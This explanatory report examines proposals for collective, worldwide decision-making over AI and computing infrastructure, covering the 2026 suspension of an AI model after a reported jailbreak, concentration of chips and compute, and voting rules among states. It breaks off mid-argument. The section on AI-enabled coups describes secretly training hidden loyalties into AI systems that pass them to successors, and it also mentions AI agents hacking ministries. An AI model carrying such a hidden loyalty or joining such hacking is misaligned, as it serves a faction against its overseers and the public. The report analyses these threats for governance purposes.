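# Collective decision-making over AI and digital infrastructure: proposals to give humanity broadly, not a few states and firms, control

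## What a collective decision procedure is and what it would have to govern

A collective decision procedure is a fixed way for many parties to reach one decision. Examples include elections, jury trials and votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Researchers, governments and several AI companies have proposed such procedures for artificial intelligence (AI) and the computing and network infrastructure under it, because a few firms and states now make the main choices. *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, a 2026 opinion piece from the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, describes the field as driven by "a handful of companies, investors and researchers". The proposals range from voting among states to assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, and vary considerably in how binding their results would be.

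### The release of one model

A collective decision procedure would have to govern decisions such as whether to release a new frontier AI model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic began to offer Claude Fable 5. Three days later, it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. To ensure it complied, the company switched both models off for every customer. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.

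The US Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and Anthropic said that access to Fable 5 would start to return on 1 July. The Geek's Russian-language report *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* cites Politico as saying that Anthropic agreed in exchange to strengthen its search for risks, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity.

Within about three weeks, one company released a model, one government in effect withdrew it, and the two settled the terms of its return. British customers also lost access, according to Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI and online safety, who tied the episode to technological sovereignty in remarks reported by the Estonian site am.ee in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that gave it no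 vote in these decisions.

Many others could have had a say, including Anthropic's staff, allied governments, paying customers, and the people whose hospitals and banks a cyberattack would hit. A say could mean a comment that the company is free to ignore, a vote, or a veto, which lets one party block a decision alone.

### The layers of control

Release is one of several points at which somebody decides for everyone else. Control over AI and digital infrastructure has at least five layers, each involving a different decision.

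- Chips: which countries may buy the processors that train AI models? At the end of November 2026 US lawmakers were negotiating over export bills, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.
- Data centres and cloud services: should the owner of a large data centre rent capacity to a developer it knows little about? Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, point out that easier access to compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) helps small groups to build models, while limits on compute can stop malicious ones from doing so.
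- Models: should a company start to train a more capable system, and when? Anthropic announced in the same November that it would put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.
- Access and deployment: who may use a finished model? In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would approve access "customer by customer", OpenAI's chief executive told staff, as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported.
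- Internet names and addresses: should the directory that lets computers find one another drop a country's domain, such as .fr or .ke? A state that lost its domain would keep its machines, but most users could no longer reach its websites by name.

Whoever controls one layer can often undo someone else's decision at another. In June, export control, a legal tool familiar from the chip trade, cut off access to a model.

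Release also comes late in the development of an AI system. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, start collective decisions much earlier, with whether to build and deploy a system for a given purpose at all. Choices about training data, labels, architecture and objectives follow, and a small number of people typically make them. A model can also raise safety concerns without being released. In November 2026 Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, relaying Axios, reported that employees of both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If that is right, a procedure that covers only public release would leave out a good part of what people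 fear.

### Five parts of any procedure

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a democratic process as having two inputs, a remit (the question and its limits) and a constituent population, and one output, a decision. This description works well for a citizens' assembly, but decisions about AI also raise difficult questions about timing and obedience. It therefore helps to distinguish five parts of a procedure: who takes part; who sets the agenda and supplies the evidence; how the procedure combines views; how fast it can make and revise a decision; and what makes the decision binding.

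Participation in the Fable case was about as narrow as possible, since only one company took part in the release decision and only one government in the withdrawal. A wider procedure might have included other governments, or a few hundred people chosen by lot from the countries where Anthropic sells. Bachmann and colleagues count every affected party as a stakeholder, including the general public. They accept that advocacy groups or regulators may have to stand in for people who lack the technical knowledge, which would narrow participation somewhat.

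The wording of the question can matter as much as the list of voters. The directive settled whether foreigners could use the model. An assembly might instead have asked which safeguards would make it fit for sale to anyone, and could have reached a quite different answer from the same facts. The two sides also relied on different evidence. The government had a demonstration of the jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed it and found that it exposed a small number of minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company also pointed to thousands of hours of prior testing, some of it by the US government. Nobody independent of both parties publicly judged between these accounts. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later proposed mandatory testing by government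 agencies or by outside organisations that they license. Such testing would at least give a procedure common evidence to start from.

A collective decision procedure, unlike an order from a single official, has to combine different views. The method of counting them matters because a release is rarely a plain yes or no. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants want a full release, 35 want a release to vetted partners and 25 want none. If the largest group wins, the model gets a full release. But the 25 who want no release presumably prefer vetted partners to full release, so a vote between those two options would favor vetted partners by 60 to 40, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn conflicting preferences into one decision, examines the defects of each counting method. Bachmann and colleagues apply it to AI development, where they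 say developers usually combine such preferences implicitly or not at all.

The narrow procedure did well on speed. According to The Geek, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the reversal took less than three weeks. Few international bodies could do either as quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI's encounter with political institutions to the hobbits' dealings with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The comparison supports his case for urgency but leaves out that an institution can do its slow work beforehand. A wide group can spend a year agreeing on the conditions under which a small one must act within the hour. It should plan just as carefully for how to revise those decisions, since a fast decision that nobody can reverse is worse than a slow one.

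What made the directive bind was American law. For procedures that a company or government sets up itself, Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale of six levels, which measure how much power passes from a "unilateral authority", meaning whoever could otherwise decide alone. Their worked example concerns rules on persuasion by AI. Applied to the release of a model, with a company as the authority and an assembly as the democratic process, the scale looks like this:

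| Level | Role of the democratic process | What happens at a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | The company decides. |
| L1 | Informs | The assembly advises when the company asks, and the company interprets the advice. |
| L2 | Specifies | The assembly's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a process fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | Binds | The company must carry out the decision if it is feasible. |
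| L4 | Starts automatically | Every planned release triggers a binding process. |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run. |

At L1 the company decides what to ask and when, and it keeps all of its formal power. It gives up some of that power at L2 but keeps the final say until L3. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels blindly, because a binding process with uninformed or unrepresentative members locks in a bad decision.

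The Fable case shows another difficulty with the scale, which measures what one authority hands over. In June 2026 there were two authorities, Anthropic and the government above it. Even if Anthropic had bound itself at L3 to an assembly's verdict, it would still have had to obey the directive. The framework reasonably allows for legal limits of this kind, but they mean that a company can keep its promise only as far as its government permits.

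Law can bind companies far better than a promise can, and some companies now ask for it. Two days before the directive, Amodei wrote that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then outlined legislation that included risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. According to The Business Times, the US government would gain authority to halt a model too powerful to contain. American voters would have some say in that decision through Congress, but for everyone else it would move from a foreign company to a foreign government.

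### Legitimacy and the meanings of "democratising AI"

Legitimacy is the standing that leads people to accept a decision they disagree with, because of how the decision-makers reached it or what it achieves. Seger and colleagues define it by procedure, as "a state of acceptance that the decision-making process was fair and well-considered", which does not require anyone to think the decision was the best one. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) holds that a satisfying democratic theory must also cover outcomes. A decision can benefit people who had no say in it. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as the US government feared, the directive protected people in Britain who had no part in it, and some of them might accept it for that reason. But they would need to know the reason, and a letter without details tells them little about it.

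Open Government Partnership goes further and claims that AI can be democratically legitimate only through continuing open deliberation with the people it affects. This is too strong as a claim about legitimacy in general. Most passengers accept the rulings of air-safety regulators without having deliberated on them, presumably because aeroplanes rarely crash. The claim is more convincing where people disagree about what a good outcome would be, as they do with much of AI.

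Companies often promise something that sounds similar when they speak of "democratising AI". Seger and colleagues sort the phrase into four meanings:

- Wider use. Microsoft spoke of taking AI "from the ivory towers" and making it accessible to all.
- Wider participation in development. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, in a project that the company Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded.
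- Wider sharing of profits. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1%.
- Wider control, which the paper calls the democratisation of governance: influence over the decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is to be built, used and shared.

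Using an AI system does not give people control over it, because whoever grants access can take it back. Fable's customers had the model on a Friday morning and lost it that evening, and it made no difference how many of them there were. Profits can also be shared widely without giving the recipients a say in decisions. A household that receives a share of an AI company's windfall has no more influence over the next release than it had before. The Windfall Clause would also apply only to companies that volunteered for it.

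Participation in development is the harder case. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with adequate hardware can run and alter it, and no supplier can switch it off remotely. This gives people a real means of refusal. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion on roughly this ground, saying that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control the most powerful technology in the world. But as Seger and colleagues observe, he was not commenting on how such a high-stakes decision should be made, or by whom. His company alone chose to publish, and nobody can recall the copies. Weights can also become public without the developer choosing to publish them. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, but they leaked to the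 public a week later.

Giving more people control over AI can reduce access to it. A tool for discovering drugs can also be used to discover poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it. An informed public might well vote to license a small number of users and share the resulting medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that "broad accessibility" would be a more honest name for much of what companies now call democratisation.

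### Who should have a say

Most of the proposals rest on the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) takes this principle from the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas and applies it to systems that influence loans, university admissions and political news. The principle does not specify how much weight each person's say should have, and there are three rival ways to decide this.

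One collective decision procedure is to count every state equally. The best reason for it is practical, as rules on frontier AI have to hold nearly everywhere because bad actors can move or disguise their location. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) compares this to terrorism, cybersecurity, climate and pandemics, and notes that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in the present discussions. That supports including every state. The case for giving them equal votes also depends on the fact that each government makes the law on its own territory, so one that is free to stay outside has little reason to join with less than an equal vote. A state with most of the world's chips will object that it has even less reason to join unless its vote counts for more.

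Another option is to count every person equally, for moral reasons. Ovadya and colleagues list, among the standard justifications of democracy, that it distributes power in line with people's equal moral worth and guards against domination. Counting states equally fits poorly with equal moral worth, because it gives a resident of Tuvalu, which has some 10,000 people, more than 100,000 times the weight of a resident of India. But no world electorate exists, and many governments would not let their citizens vote freely in one. *Architecture Without an Architect* doubts whether "we, the peoples" can handle AI governance at all.

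The remaining answer gives people a say in proportion to what they have at stake. The case for it is strongest when a small group has much to lose and a large group barely cares. If a company wants to build a data centre beside a town with little water, equal votes across the country would let millions of people who would get slightly faster chatbots outvote the residents who depend on the town's wells. For the release of a frontier model, the distribution of stakes depends on the danger being considered. A catastrophe would threaten everybody, so weighting votes by stakes would give people a nearly equal say. Job losses would fall heavily on some occupations and hardly touch others. Somebody therefore has to measure the stakes, and whoever does so has a large influence on the outcome. Bachmann and colleagues expect the right weights to differ between stages of development and would set them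 democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Choosing the council's members would again raise the question of how much say each person should have.

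## How few states and firms decide now, and why that is feared

Control is concentrated when a few states or firms can decide for everyone else, who cannot refuse or reverse the decision. Market shares are the usual evidence for this, but they are a rough guide at best. A company can sell most of the world's AI chips and still need a government's permission to export them. It helps to ask what the holder of each share could stop others from doing.

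### Shares of chips, computing power and models

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier AI but relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could therefore disrupt the whole industry. TSMC has only limited control over who gets AI, however, because its factories depend on American and Dutch equipment, and the US government uses that dependence to limit which Chinese customers it may supply.

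Cloud computing is somewhat less concentrated. For the same quarter, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 30% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The figures cover every kind of computing, from shop websites to payroll, and leave out the data centres that companies such as Meta build for their own use. These shares matter most to small AI developers, which will probably have to rent from one of the three.

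*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only some 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the exact split is uncertain. A machine's location determines which country's courts and police can reach it, but its owner may be somewhere else. Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

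Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed 40 of the notable models of 2024 to American institutions, 15 to Chinese ones and 3 to European ones. "Notable" is a much looser standard than "frontier", though, and the list of companies the US government contacts about new models may be a better guide to who builds frontier AI. Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that in August 2026 the government privately circulated its framework for early government access to new models to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cost keeps most newcomers out. Stanger cites an estimate that the largest data-centre operators will spend $700 billion on new infrastructure in 2026, and notes that one AI developer has committed to spend $250 billion with a single cloud provider.

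Stanger argues that frontier AI is centralised in three ways, because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and sets the terms of use. This describes Google well but Anthropic less well, since Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic and is a major investor in it. In such cases several firms share control, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each has.

### Who takes part in international initiatives

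In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI checked which states took part in seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G20's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, later gave the number of states in none as "fully a hundred" in *Architecture Without an Architect*.

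The count measures participation, not control. Italy and Canada took part in all seven initiatives, but neither could have kept Fable 5 online in June 2026. China is not among the seven states at the top of the count, yet it probably has more influence over frontier AI than any of them except the United States. Participation and control do match for most of the 118 states, which neither took part in the initiatives nor had AI chips.

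Participation has widened since the 2024 count. The UN General Assembly has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) lists both among the steps towards a framework centred on the UN. Every member state can join the dialogue, so a new count that included it would show much wider participation. But the panel can only give advice, the dialogue is only for discussion, and neither can make rules that bind states or companies.

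### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026 was a private "is informed" letter from the US Commerce Department. The department uses such letters to require one company to get a licence for a particular export. They take effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule would need (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

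Very few officials had to agree to the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for ordinary export licences.

A private company may have prompted the withdrawal of Fable. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein, press reports named Amazon as the partner. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". If the reports are right, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of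 its suppliers, had more influence over the withdrawal than any foreign government.

Anthropic itself then decided to cut Americans off too, because it could not reliably sort its customers by nationality. In a statement quoted in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, it complained of having to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Three days after Fable's launch, that was presumably the number of people who could have used it, not the number who had. All of them still had access to Anthropic's older models. The interruption was worse for businesses whose own software called Fable automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised these businesses to trace every such connection.

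The US government chose the order in which access was restored. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Hospitals and power companies elsewhere had to wait. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the original letter, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The restored model came with new filters against cyber misuse, which users had no part in negotiating. For the first weeks, the filters would also divert some routine coding work to an older model, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

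They also had little means of appeal. Anthropic could seek a licence or negotiate, and chose to negotiate. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the letter, limited everyone else's options. It exempts export-control decisions from the parts of US administrative law that require consultation on new rules and let people challenge an agency in court. People can still bring narrower claims, such as that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution.

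One customer, Legion, sued the US government on 23 June over its export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. "Existential" seems exaggerated, since Legion's other models still worked, but the legal argument was serious. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights or code, and that the department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. No court decided the question, because Legion dropped its claims after the government rescinded the directive, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic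 Embargo Is Lifted*. A customer in Nairobi or Lyon could probably have done little more than ask its own government to complain to Washington.

The government may well have been right about the danger, but it could use the same letter against another company at any time. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

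### Seizure of power by a small group

The fears about concentrated control go well beyond interrupted service. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might use AI to take over a country. Their starting point is that coups have always needed a lot of cooperation. Somebody must hold the streets and run the ministries, and those people can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. AI could remove this check in four steps:

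1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and technical staff.
2. A leader arranges for those systems to obey him alone. He may do so openly, as commander, or secretly, by having a hidden loyalty trained into them. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
3. The same leader has sole access to the strongest systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons, so that his opponents have nothing comparable.
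4. He takes power, and the people who would once have had to help him no longer matter.

The argument depends on three uncertain assumptions. The first is that AI can replace people in using physical force as well as in office work, which would require large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons. The second is that a hidden loyalty would work reliably and escape detection. The third is that the lead over everyone else would last long enough for the group to exploit it. This depends most directly on how concentrated control is, so the paper recommends giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities. It also recommends audits for hidden loyalties.

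A single company or government department can decide who may use an advanced AI model without anyone else's approval. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its most capable model only to some 50 vetted partners, which Stanger thinks may have been the responsible course. For a few days in June, the US government in effect chose who could use Mythos 5. Neither case suggests that anyone was planning a coup.

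### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anybody seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers, whom they had to keep more or less content.

Suppose AI becomes cheaper than people at nearly every job. Firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that do not. Wages shrink as a share of income, and governments come to depend on taxing AI companies instead of workers. These governments have less reason to pay for schools or fear strikes, and they can use AI to police protests. Their laws start to favour the companies that fund them, which speeds up the replacement of workers. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial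 precedent, since many of their rulers, who needed little from their citizens, have given them little say.

This account assumes that AI can replace almost all human work, that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors, and that people's rights ultimately depend on their usefulness. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Norway is rich in oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence in most rich countries. However, those countries still need younger people's labour, and no country has yet had to sustain a democracy when it needed nobody's labour.

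Spreading control among more firms might not help, because a thousand competing companies could replace their workers as thoroughly as three could, and perhaps faster. A collective decision procedure might help if it could restrain all companies at once, but people would have to set it up while governments still needed their consent.

### Private decisions about catastrophic risk

The remaining fear is that companies will train or release dangerous models because they collect the profit while other people bear most of the risk. This could happen without a plot or a transformed economy. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, an opinion piece by a former UNESCO official, says that in no other sector may private companies assess their own products' risks and decide whether they are safe to release. This is an exaggeration, since American makers of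 dietary supplements, for instance, sell their products without prior approval. But a bad frontier model, unlike a bad supplement, could harm people who have never used it.

A made-up example shows how far a developer's interests can diverge from the world's. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the gain, so the world should refuse. Suppose also that the developer is worth $1 trillion, a little more than the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). It can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it should go ahead if it cares only about money.

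Executives also care about other things, including staying alive, and a large enough catastrophe would kill them too. The argument assumes that the risk is more than negligible, which many people dispute. It also assumes that neither courts nor regulators would make the company pay beforehand, through insurance or licensing, and recent evidence supports the critics on this second assumption. The Business Times notes that when AI agents hacked companies and government ministries in 2026, the developers faced no consequences apart from an investigation in Australia. It calls for a pause in developing the most advanced models until lawmakers have settled who is liable.

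### The case for few controllers

One reason to want fewer AI developers is that any one of them might endanger everyone. Suppose that several companies can each build a dangerous system, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is just under 10% with two companies and about 40% with ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

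A small number of developers is also easier to guard and inspect. There are fewer copies of the weights to steal, and an inspector can feasibly visit a dozen data centres. The Fable directive worked within hours because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, nobody could have recalled them. Even Stanger, who objects strongly to centralisation, accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger a system that can help make a pathogen. She proposes that users prove their identity before they reach the dangerous capabilities, and that the rest stay open.

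These are good reasons to limit how many parties hold a dangerous system, but much weaker reasons to let those parties decide what to do with it. A dozen guarded data centres could operate under rules that a very large number of people had helped to write, and they would be no harder to inspect. The security argument does rule out broadening control simply by giving everybody a copy of the system.

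Defenders of the present arrangement also point out that nobody's lead lasts. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it defended Fable by saying that other public models could find the same flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Consumer hardware is improving too. Stanger says laptops due on sale in autumn 2026 can run a 120-billion-parameter model, which she describes as approaching frontier capability.

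Open models lag by only three months, so they give ordinary users a fairly good means of refusal. They would protect less well against a coup, because three months may be long enough to carry one out if AI is speeding up its own development. Average scores may also hide a longer lag in important skills such as hacking. And open models still depend on a few companies, which can stop publishing the weights of new models without giving users a vote.

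The two halves of this case are in tension. If open models catch up within months, keeping dangerous capabilities in a few safe hands works only for months. If they stay well behind, the few controllers have a lasting advantage, and the fear of a power grab becomes harder to dismiss. Anyone relying on both arguments would have to show that open models catch up in harmless skills but stay behind in dangerous ones. That seems difficult to ensure, because ordinary programming has so much in common with hacking.

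### Who "we" are

Writing about these dangers tends to end with what "we" should do. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's 600-page book on AI governance, Chesterman objects that the word "we" conceals who has power. A quick search of the book found the word more than 400 times. Explaining why humanity needs global rules is different from explaining why the states and companies that could create them would do so.

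On Chesterman's account, states and companies also have different kinds of power. States can close markets, cut off supplies of chips and coerce firms. Companies decide what to build, how fast to build it, what safeguards to add and when to release it, and they have the expertise that any rule would depend on. In the Fable case, the Commerce Department could stop the model but could not have built it or repaired its safeguards, so it had to bargain with the company that could.

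An election can also change how a state uses its power over AI. The Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. The UN has less power. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its member states committed to making their digital laws compatible with international law by 2030, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

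*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that states use their power over AI companies sparingly because they compete with one another and often gain more by relying on a powerful company than by constraining it. Although the United States' directive against Anthropic shut down the best product of one of the country's leading firms, the government's retreat within three weeks fits this account quite well. Three days into the ban, Rozenshtein observed that the government, too, wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

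Reis adds a third group to states and companies, the researchers and engineers who build the systems. They are scarce and hard to replace, and in 2018 Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military programme. Reis concedes that such resistance has since weakened. It would presumably weaken further if AI took over more of the research.

Anyone who proposes that humanity should decide about AI therefore has to explain who would carry out the decisions. A vote among all the world's governments could include the 118 states that the UN found were taking part in none of the seven initiatives. But to stop a release, those governments would still need the cooperation of the company that runs the model, or of a government that can give that company orders.

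## Decisions by states: who votes and with what weight

Governments can combine their votes in several ways, and for AI the voting rule may matter more than the arguments. Suppose a group of states proposes that no company may release a frontier model until an independent body has tested it, and the United States, home to most of the companies concerned, opposes this. The proposal could pass under one rule and fail under another, even if every government voted the same way under both.

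### Five voting rules

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no government present formally objects. The World Trade Organization makes nearly all its decisions this way, so any of its more than 160 members can block a decision. The testing proposal would fail there unless its supporters persuaded the United States not to object, probably by weakening the text. Consensus also tends to be slow. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a convention that works by consensus, and in November 2026 they merely extended the talks until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

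Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting yes or no, while "important questions", such as peace and security, need two-thirds. The testing proposal might well pass. But the Assembly can only recommend such a rule to governments, so the United States would be free to ignore it.

The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by each country's financial stake in it. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and because the biggest decisions need 85%, it can block them alone. An AI organisation on this model might weight votes by each state's compute or its funding for safety testing. Either weighting would favour states that already have a lot of power over AI.

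The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, uses a double majority. A law normally needs the support of 55% of the governments (15 of 27), and they must represent 65% of the EU's people. Ministers approved the EU's AI Act under this rule in 2024. Under the same rule worldwide, the testing proposal would need the support of 107 governments representing 65% of humanity. The United States, with 4% of the world's people, could not block it alone. India and China, with about 35% between them, could block it with little or no help. The EU prevents a few large countries from blocking a law this way by requiring a blocking minority to include at least four governments.

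The UN Security Council has 15 members, and a decision needs nine votes with none of the five permanent members against. Its decisions can bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which called the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used to do harm. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States is a permanent member and can veto the testing proposal, so it would have no chance of passing.

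The United States can veto binding resolutions in the UN Security Council, and although other states can outvote it in the General Assembly, resolutions passed there don't bind it. EU governments, by contrast, have to apply a law even when they lose the Council vote on it. They agreed to this beforehand, by treaty, as part of joining a common market they badly wanted to be in.

### Measuring voting power

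A state's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often it can change the result. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better measure, based on every group of voters with enough votes to pass a proposal. A voter is decisive in a group if the group would lose without it. A voter's Banzhaf index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

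In an example with three states, A and B have 4 votes each and C has 1. The quota, the number of votes needed to pass a decision, is first 5 and then 6.

| Group in favour | Decisive with a quota of 5 | Decisive with a quota of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B (8 votes) | A, B | A, B |
| A and C (5 votes) | A, C | The proposal fails |
| B and C (5 votes) | B, C | The proposal fails |
| A, B and C (9 votes) | Nobody | A, B |

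With a quota of 5, any two states can pass a proposal and no state can do so alone. Each state therefore has two of the six decisive positions, which gives C a third of the power with a ninth of the votes. With a quota of 6, A and B have two decisive positions each and C has none, so C can still speak and vote but its vote never changes the result.

In the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on these proposals, because the other states all had even numbers of votes and so could never total exactly 11.

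The index also measures how much power the veto gives. If abstentions are ignored, each permanent member of the Security Council has 16.7% of the decisive positions and each elected member has 1.7%, a ratio of about ten to one, even though every member has one vote.

If an AI organisation weighted votes by compute, using Pilz and colleagues' rough estimates of 2025 shares, the United States would have 75 votes, China 15 and all other states, voting as a bloc, 10. Under a simple majority, the United States would have all the power. With a quota of 80, it would need the support of either China or the bloc, and power would divide 60%, 20% and 20%. With a quota of 90, the United States and China would each have half the power and the bloc would have none. Raising the quota from 80 to 90 would therefore take away the only power small states had, although negotiators often defend a high quota as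 a protection for them.

The index describes the voting rule but not the politics around it. It treats every combination of voters as equally likely, although EU governments, for example, usually vote together on such matters at the UN. It also leaves out who chose the question put to the vote.

### Equal states and equal people

Giving each state one vote represents people very unequally. According to the UN's 2024 population estimates, the smallest 129 of its 193 member states, two-thirds of the total, had about 720 million people in 2025, just under 9% of humanity. The smallest 97, enough for a simple majority if everyone votes, had 3.4%. These states have never voted as a bloc and have little reason to do so on AI, since they include countries as different as Singapore, Norway and the Central African Republic. But the figures make it hard to present an Assembly vote as the voice of the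 world's people.

Weighting votes by population would seem to be the obvious correction. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, argued in 1946 that it would give people in large countries too much influence. His argument has three steps:

1. Your vote decides a national election between two options only if everyone else splits evenly. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this in a country of *n* voters is about √(2/π*n*). In a country of one million it is about 1 in 1,250. In a country of 100 million it is about 1 in 12,500.
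2. Your influence on a world decision is that chance multiplied by the chance that your country's vote decides the result among states.
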